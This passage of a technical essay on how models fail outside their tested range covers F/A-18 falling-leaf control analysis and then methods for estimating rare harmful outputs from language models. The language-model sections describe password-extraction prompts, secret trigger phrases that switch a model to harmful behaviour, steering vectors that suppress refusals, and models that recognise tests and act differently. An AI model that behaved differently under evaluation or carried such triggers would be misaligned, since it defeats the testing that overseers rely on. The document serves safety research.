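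An automatic controller causes the same difficulty. If it always moves the tail surfaces in proportion to the angle of attack, engineers cannot separate the effect of the angle from the effect of the tail using the data. They therefore add test signals that do not depend on the motion. A common one is a doublet, in which a control moves one way and then the other. The signals must last long enough to excite the slower motions, and be large enough to stand out from the measurement noise but small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Because the signals must be this small, good data for a linear model contain almost no information about large motions.

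A model can fit its data closely and still be wrong outside their range, as an invented example shows. Suppose a disturbance *x* changes at the rate −*x* + *x*³. Small disturbances die out, but any disturbance larger than 1 grows without limit. If all the data lie between −0.1 and 0.1, a straight line explains more than 99.999% of the variance in the rate of change. The fitted line predicts that the system recovers from a disturbance of any size.

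### The falling-leaf motion

In the falling leaf, an F/A-18 rolls and yaws back and forth while it loses lift and descends. The roll rate can reach 120 degrees per second, the angle of attack 70 degrees and the sideslip 40 degrees. One cycle of the slowest form takes about 7 seconds. Validation of the original control system did not reveal the motion, and several aircraft were lost. In 2001, the US Navy and Boeing revised the controller, mainly by making it respond to sideslip and its rate of change. In later flight tests with aggressive maneuvers, the revised controller suppressed the falling leaf.

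Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011), in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode*, tested whether standard analysis methods would have distinguished the two controllers. They fitted polynomials to published flight data from a research version of the aircraft and combined them with the equations of motion. The resulting nonlinear model can reproduce a falling leaf. They derived linear models from it at eight trim points, in level flight and in turns, with and without sideslip.

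Engineers commonly judge a controller by its gain margin and phase margin. The gain margin is how much a control signal can be strengthened or weakened before the aircraft becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much the signal can be delayed. Certification typically requires a gain margin of at least 6 decibels, which is a factor of two, and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees. More advanced methods allow for errors in several parts of the model at once. The table gives results from the linear half of the study for turns with 10 degrees of sideslip.

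| Measure | Original controller | Revised controller |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin, rudder | 20.8 dB | 20.5 dB |
| Phase margin, rudder | 68.7° | 69.5° |
| Tolerated error in the control channels, each on its own | 53% | 55% |
| Tolerated error when the channels affect one another | 33% | 49% |
| Tolerated error in the aerodynamic coefficients | 36% | 50% |

The two controllers have almost the same gain and phase margins, well above the requirements. The revised controller does better in the advanced tests, particularly when one control channel can affect another, as happens in the falling leaf. But Chakraborty and colleagues say that neither controller looked prone to loss of control. The revised controller's advantage is visible only in a comparison, and the engineers who approved the original had no revised version to compare it with.

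### How far the aircraft can stray and still recover

The important question for a nonlinear system is how large a disturbance it can recover from. Its region of attraction is the set of starting conditions from which it returns to the trim point. In the invented system above, this is every *x* between −1 and 1. A linear model can't have such a limit, because if it recovers from small disturbances it recovers from all of them.

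Chakraborty and colleagues looked for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. They measured the size of a departure by dividing each quantity by its typical range, such as 10 degrees for sideslip and 25 degrees for angle of attack, and adding the squares. A departure of 25 degrees in angle of attack alone therefore has a size of 1, and one of 50 degrees has a size of 4.

They found an upper limit by simulation. The program picked random starting conditions on a large ellipsoid and shrank the ellipsoid slightly each time the simulated aircraft failed to recover. It ran 2 million simulations for each controller.

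The lower limit came from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the trim point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. For the invented system, *V* = *x*² works. Its rate of change is −2*x*²(1 − *x*²), which is negative for every nonzero *x* between −1 and 1. This shows, without any simulation, that every disturbance in that range must shrink.

An aircraft model needs a much more complicated Lyapunov function, which a computer can search for if the model's equations are polynomials. The program looks for a function whose required properties it can prove by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which are never negative. For instance, *x*² − 2*xy* + 2*y*² equals (*x* − *y*)² + *y*², so it cannot be negative.

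| Size of the ellipsoid | Original controller | Revised controller |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, with the function from the linear model | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |
| Proved, with a better quadratic function | 0.89 | 3.72 |
| Proved, with a fourth-degree function | 2.01 | 4.30 |
| Smallest with a known failure to recover | 2.30 | 5.90 |

The true size lies between 2.01 and 2.30 for the original controller and between 4.30 and 5.90 for the revised one. The ranges do not overlap, so the revised controller recovers from larger disturbances, at least in this model. Its proved ellipsoid has 14 times the volume of the original's, but this figure exaggerates the improvement because the ellipsoid has seven dimensions. In any one direction, it is 46% wider.

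The function from the linear model guarantees recovery only for departures of about 2 degrees in angle of attack, while the fourth-degree function guarantees it for about 35 degrees with the original controller. Computing the fourth-degree function took nearly eight hours, compared with about seven minutes for the improved quadratic function. The method is practical only for models with up to about ten variables.

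Random simulation alone would have been less reliable. On a more complete model of the aircraft, 10,000 random simulations of the revised controller found no failures at sizes below 12. Chakraborty and colleagues then took a starting condition that led to failure in the simplified model, increased it by 10%, and found a failure at about 7. *Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (2021) also warns that random simulations can miss nonlinear effects, citing the falling leaf as an example.

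### An analysis that extrapolates too

The recovery regions extend beyond the data they are based on. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted their simplified equations for angles of attack from −5 to 45 degrees and sideslip of up to 10 degrees. For the revised controller, the proved region covers angles of attack from −32 to 72 degrees and sideslip of up to 21 degrees. The original flight data reached an angle of attack of only 60 degrees. They included no flights with sideslip, so the team assumed that the effects of sideslip grow in proportion to the sideslip angle.

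They acknowledge that the region may be larger than the range in which the simplified model is valid. To check, they compared the simplified model with their more complete equations at 30,000 points for each controller, and the two differed by less than 10% at about nine points in ten. They also started many simulations of the complete model inside the proved regions, and all recovered. But both models use the same aerodynamic data, so their agreement is not evidence about a real aircraft at 70 degrees. The flight tests are better evidence that the revised controller works, although they do not confirm the size of the region.

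In one comparison with flight data, the simulated angle of attack fell and rose much as the real aircraft's did when the tail surfaces moved. But these surfaces hardly affect roll, yaw or sideslip, so the comparison could not test the part of the model that produces the falling leaf.

The polynomials also fitted poorly in part of the range covered by the data. Between 25 and 40 degrees, the force that pitches the nose changes sharply, and the fitted curve smooths this out because a curve of that type cannot follow the data. At one trim point in that range, the model's main pitching oscillation was about twice as fast as in a published model.

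### Signs that a model is out of its range

Both models failed for the same reason. Fitting a model sets its coefficients to match the data, but its predictions beyond the data depend on the type of formula chosen. The straight line −*x* and the curve −*x* + *x*³ are almost identical for small disturbances, so no measure of fit to data in that range, including cross-validation, can show which one holds for large disturbances.

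The easiest precaution is to measure how far a new case is from the data. For Crater, this would have taken a few minutes with a list of the test pieces. A Gaussian process does something similar automatically through its error estimate, although that estimate relies on its own assumptions. The main drawback is false alarms. If each of 100 independent inputs has a 1% chance of falling outside its tested range, 63% of new cases will have at least one input out of range. Reviewers could hardly use the model if they stopped for every alarm, but if they get used to ignoring alarms, they may ignore an important one. Distance also depends on the choice of variables. For example, Columbia's foam exceeded the tested range by a factor of 3 in diameter and 400 in volume.

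Engineers can also look for conditions under which the physics changes. A thin panel under a broad load breaks differently from a tile that crushes under pressure, and the airflow over a wing changes when the wing stalls. *Bifucation analysis of the flight dynamics of a fighter aircraft* (Kolb, 2017) applies a mathematical version of this idea, bifurcation analysis, to the F-18. The method follows a model's steady states as a control setting changes and finds where new steady states or oscillations appear. It can predict abrupt changes in behavior, but only with a nonlinear model that already contains them. Reviewers of an opaque design may not know its internal mechanism, but they often know some physical limits, such as the voltage at which a transistor saturates or the temperature at which a material softens. They can treat predictions beyond those limits as unsupported.

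Targeted tests provide the strongest evidence but are the hardest to carry out. Wing panels were so scarce that investigators practiced on fiberglass copies and fired at only two real panels. Deliberately flying a fighter toward a loss of control puts the aircraft and pilot at risk. Detailed simulation can replace some tests, but it takes time to prepare. According to the Board, there were programs before the accident that could handle larger debris than Crater could, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because of the time needed to check them against tests. *Test and Analysis Correlation of Form Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing* describes how engineers used one such program during the investigation and compared its results with the panel 8 test.

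Reviewers can reduce the risk by moving outward from the tested range in small steps and comparing each result with the prediction. In the invented system, a straight line fitted to small disturbances predicts a recovery rate of about 0.5 at *x* = 0.5, but the true rate is 0.375. Reviewers would see that the rate was about a quarter below the prediction well before they reached the point of no return at *x* = 1. But each step needs new runs, and the method works only if the behavior changes gradually. The combination lock described earlier would give no warning, and a brittle panel may show little damage just below the load that breaks it.

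## Interactions and rare outputs in language models

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. Its developers can record every step of the calculation, but a reviewer could not follow so many steps. The reactor study had about a hundred inputs, but a long prompt has thousands, because each word is an input. Researchers have adapted surrogate models to find which words interact, and rare-event methods to estimate how often a language model will produce an output that has not yet appeared in tests.

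### Hiding parts of a prompt

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions by replacing some of the words in a prompt with a placeholder, running the model, and recording one number. This number is the score for "positive" if the model classifies film reviews, or how likely the model still is to give its original answer if it writes text. The method uses no internal data, so it also works on commercial models that report output probabilities.

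One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". With simplified, invented scores, the experiment could give these results:

| "never" | "fails" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | +1 |
| hidden | visible | −1 |
| visible | hidden | −1 |
| hidden | hidden | +1 |

Averaged over both states of the other word, hiding either word has no effect. This is a two-input version of the parity function described earlier, and SPEX builds its surrogate model entirely from such functions:

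*f* = Σ *F*(*T*) × (−1)<sup>number of hidden words in *T*</sup>

Here *T* runs over all groups of words, and the coefficient *F*(*T*) measures the strength of each group's interaction. The table needs only one term, with a coefficient of 1 for the pair. If each word is hidden half the time, *F*(*T*)² is the variance due to the interaction within *T*, so dividing it by the total variance gives the group's Sobol index.

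### Finding a few large terms among millions

A 100-word prompt has 79 million groups of up to five words. SPEX relies on sparsity, the assumption that only a few groups have large coefficients and that these groups are small. It finds them in four steps:

1. Draw eight random sets of words and combine them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks (patterns of hidden words). Run the model on each.
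2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This sorts the coefficients into 256 bins, each containing the sum of a great many coefficients. If few are large, most bins contain at most one large one.
3. Run the masks again with an extra set of words switched between hidden and visible. A coefficient changes sign if the switched set contains an odd number of its group's words. After 40 different switches, the sequence of signs in each bin identifies the group.
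4. Subtract the identified terms from the bins, which can expose others, and repeat.

The small coefficients in a bin can make some of the signs wrong, so SPEX takes the switched sets from an error-correcting code, which is designed to repair damaged messages. With the study's settings, the basic decoder is certain to succeed if the number of words in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. For example, success is guaranteed for a group of three words with up to two wrong signs, but for a group of five only if every sign is correct.

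The program sorts the terms into bins three separate times, so terms that share a bin in one sort will probably be in different bins in another. A 100-word prompt takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model runs, and a 1,000-word prompt takes 43,008.

Kang and colleagues tested each surrogate on 10,000 new random masks. The table gives *R*², the share of variance explained. This is the same measure as *Q*² in the reactor study. The last column gives the score of the better of two methods that assign each word or sentence a separate effect and ignore interactions.

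| Task | Length | SPEX | Separate effects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

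Interactions clearly matter, but for long inputs the surrogate leaves about 30% to 50% of the variance unexplained. The test also uses badly damaged text. A random mask leaves at least 70 words of a 100-word prompt visible only about 4 times in 100,000, so applying the surrogate to a nearly complete prompt is extrapolation. Kang and colleagues partly checked this extrapolation by hiding only the few words the surrogate ranked as most influential. For long inputs, this changed the model's output more than hiding the words ranked highest by their separate effects.

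One case study shows how reviewers might use the results. The researchers changed the well-known trolley puzzle so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, leaving no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words (both uses of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"), which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, many words in an irrelevant closing sentence about stretching had harmful effects. Deleting that sentence raised the share of correct answers from 11.8% to 20.8%.

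### A surrogate that needs fewer runs

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by also assuming that if three words matter together, for example, the pairs within them usually matter too. They examined the largest terms that SPEX had found in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. For each term, they calculated what share of the groups with one fewer member were also among the largest terms. The average was above 80%.

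Gradient boosted trees suit this structure. They are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. ProxySPEX fits them to random masks, converts the trees exactly into the kind of terms SPEX uses, and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. For a 100-word prompt, the tests used about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy.

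Butler and colleagues also applied the method to a model's internal parts. They switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its score on history questions. The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours. They used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep, and the reduced model did better on new questions than one whose heads were chosen using a surrogate without interactions. This experiment did not require knowing the main heads first, unlike the search for backup heads in GPT-2. But each run switched off about half the heads, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of one or two faults in an otherwise intact model.

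### When the terms are neither few nor small

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. This could happen in a hazard analysis if a failure requires *k* particular words to be visible together (an AND gate), because the surrogate then needs 2<sup>k</sup> terms, each with a coefficient of size 1/2<sup>k</sup>. Three words give eight terms of size 0.125, which SPEX could find. Ten words give 1,024 terms of size about 0.001, and 386 of these involve more than five words. With 256 bins, about four equally large terms would fall in each, and no sequence of signs would identify any of them.

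The accuracy test might not reveal the problem. Only one random mask in 1,024 leaves all ten words visible, so a surrogate that didn't capture the failure could still explain nearly all the variance. Screening failed in the three-way example for the same reason.

ProxySPEX has difficulty even with some functions that have few terms. Butler and colleagues tested the trees on a sum of ten interactions, each involving five inputs and containing no smaller interactions, and the trees fit it less well. A decision tree chooses its first split by the effect of a single input, and here every such effect is zero. Such functions meet SPEX's assumption, so reviewers who suspect one would have a reason to do the extra runs that SPEX needs.

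Kang and colleagues write that interactions in their data usually involve fewer than five inputs. This resembles NIST's interaction rule for software, but it is weak evidence that the rule holds for language models, because SPEX has trouble finding larger groups. Both methods also only remove words from a chosen prompt, so if the model fails on a phrase that the prompt does not contain, neither method will test any input with that phrase.

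### Forecasting the worst query

If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of one million prompts would probably miss the failure, but ten billion prompts in deployment would trigger it about a hundred times (Schwarzer and Niekum 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*).

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from near misses. The same query can produce different replies, so each query has some probability *p* of producing the harmful output, even if the model refuses every time in a test. They convert this probability to a score:

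ψ = −log(−log *p*)

They then assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share *S* of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score they expect from the worst of *n* queries:

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a *p* above 10<sup>−4</sup> and one in 1,000 has a *p* above 10<sup>−3</sup>. The size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. Three more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.25, 1.69 and then 1.27, so the forecast for the worst of a million queries is 10<sup>−1.27</sup>, or about 5%.

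To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful reply to each query. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which were up to 900 times as large.

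The straight-line method's forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

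A harmful reply can be worded in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harm. The average prediction error on up to 10,000 queries was much smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude. For substances where no test query had a probability above 0.5 of producing the keyword, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether a later query would exceed that threshold.

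Many low-risk queries can together make a harmful reply likely. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query. Their forecasts of the combined risk, made from 1,000 test queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

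In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier tried to estimate such probabilities directly. They used small models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often random input would make a given word the model's top choice. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

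One approach used importance sampling, guided by a search for inputs that produce the word. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. It split each recorded activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them in every possible way, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

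Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticize that ranking because it depended on a correction that used the true answers. Without that correction, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest words because it found no suitable input. Recombining activations never gave zero but usually overestimated, which may be the better error in a safety study.

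Parulekar and Liu's own method resembles subset simulation. The margin is the gap between the target word's score and the highest other score, and the search moves through activations instead of prompts. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. The points in the search follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so some may not correspond to any real prompt. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of their worst underestimates to errors in the tails of that distribution.

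Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the query fixed and estimate the chance of a harmful reply. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes it less likely to refuse, sample replies from this altered model, and weight each one:

*P*(harm) = average of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) for each harmful reply, 0 for the rest]

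Here *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of reply *x* under the original and altered models. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/1,000 of a reply. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Testing one reply per request missed most of the requests that could produce a harmful reply. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful reply. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also affected the risk. For one request to Phi-4, it raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 0.19. A hazard analyst therefore cannot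 treat one phrasing as representative of a request.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that periodically shifts sampling toward partly written replies whose internal activations suggest they will lead to the rare event. This method does not need an altered model.

### Triggers unlike anything in the sample

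All these forecasts assume that the test contains the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low, although the larger set had only eight times as many prompts as the smaller. Jones and colleagues had used queries that a model wrote from a single instruction per substance. Real prompts are probably more varied, so a small sample is more likely to miss a dangerous kind.

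In an experiment by Schwarzer and Niekum, a model was told to keep a password secret, and they tried to extract it with ordinary tricks and a few prompts optimized by a program. The optimized prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to its scores describes only the ordinary tricks. A better formula would not help if the scores on common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

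Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model until the forecasts became accurate. This reduced the forecasts' squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. The training required examples of the rare prompts. In a run without their usual safeguard, and with a fixed split between test and deployment prompts, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

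A secret phrase that switches the model to harmful behavior would be harder still. It works like the combination lock described earlier, with tens of thousands of possible words at each step. If nearly complete phrases have no effect, extrapolation has no near misses to use. Wu and Hilton note that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the failure. They hoped activations would help where such a search fails, but activations recorded on ordinary prompts may contain no trace of the phrase either.

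### Designs that respond to being tested

A test can also mislead reviewers if the design behaves differently during tests. This can happen without any intention to deceive, if the design depends on a signal that differs between tests and ordinary use. Whether a test is under way is then an input that never varies in the data, like the temperature of Thompson's chip, so its sensitivity index is zero.

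The effect on a statistical claim can be large. Suppose a design never fails when it recognizes a test, and recognizes a share *r* of them. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% limit on the failure probability in use is no longer 3/*n* but

*p* ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − *r*)]

With 30,000 tests, the usual limit is 1 in 10,000. If the design recognizes 99% of the tests, only about 300 of them count, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. Reviewers rarely know *r*, the fraction of tests the design recognizes, and if it equals 1, no number of tests is enough.

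Anthropic has studied this kind of recognition, known as evaluation awareness, in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researcher Neel Nanda cites the study in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as an influence on his team's work. A model that recognizes tests would not necessarily act worse in ordinary use, but its test results are weaker evidence of how it will act there.

Reviewers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real use, and can compare the results with samples of the model's outputs in deployment. They could also mask parts of a test prompt to find which ones reveal that it is a test.

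### What access to the network's internals adds

Some of these estimates take less computation with access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues need the model's weights to build their altered version, and Liu and colleagues use activations to decide which replies to continue. SPEX and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues don't need this access.

Access to a model's internals also lets researchers run an experiment on test recognition that they could not run with inputs and outputs alone. If they can find the internal signal that accompanies recognition, they can suppress it, repeat the test, and see whether the behavior changes. If the behavior did not change, the result would be hard to interpret, because they might have suppressed the wrong signal or only part of the right one.

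A more ambitious aim is to calculate a failure probability from the weights without running the network on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes such a method and proves that it beats sampling for simple, very wide networks. Those networks have random, untrained weights, so the result does not yet extend to a working language model.

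Until such methods work on trained models, reviewers have to rely on partial tools. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now focuses on safety-related tasks that researchers can test on today's models. A hazard analyst could list a monitor that reads a model's internal activity as one protection among several, but would need to measure how often it misses failures before giving it credit in a fault tree.
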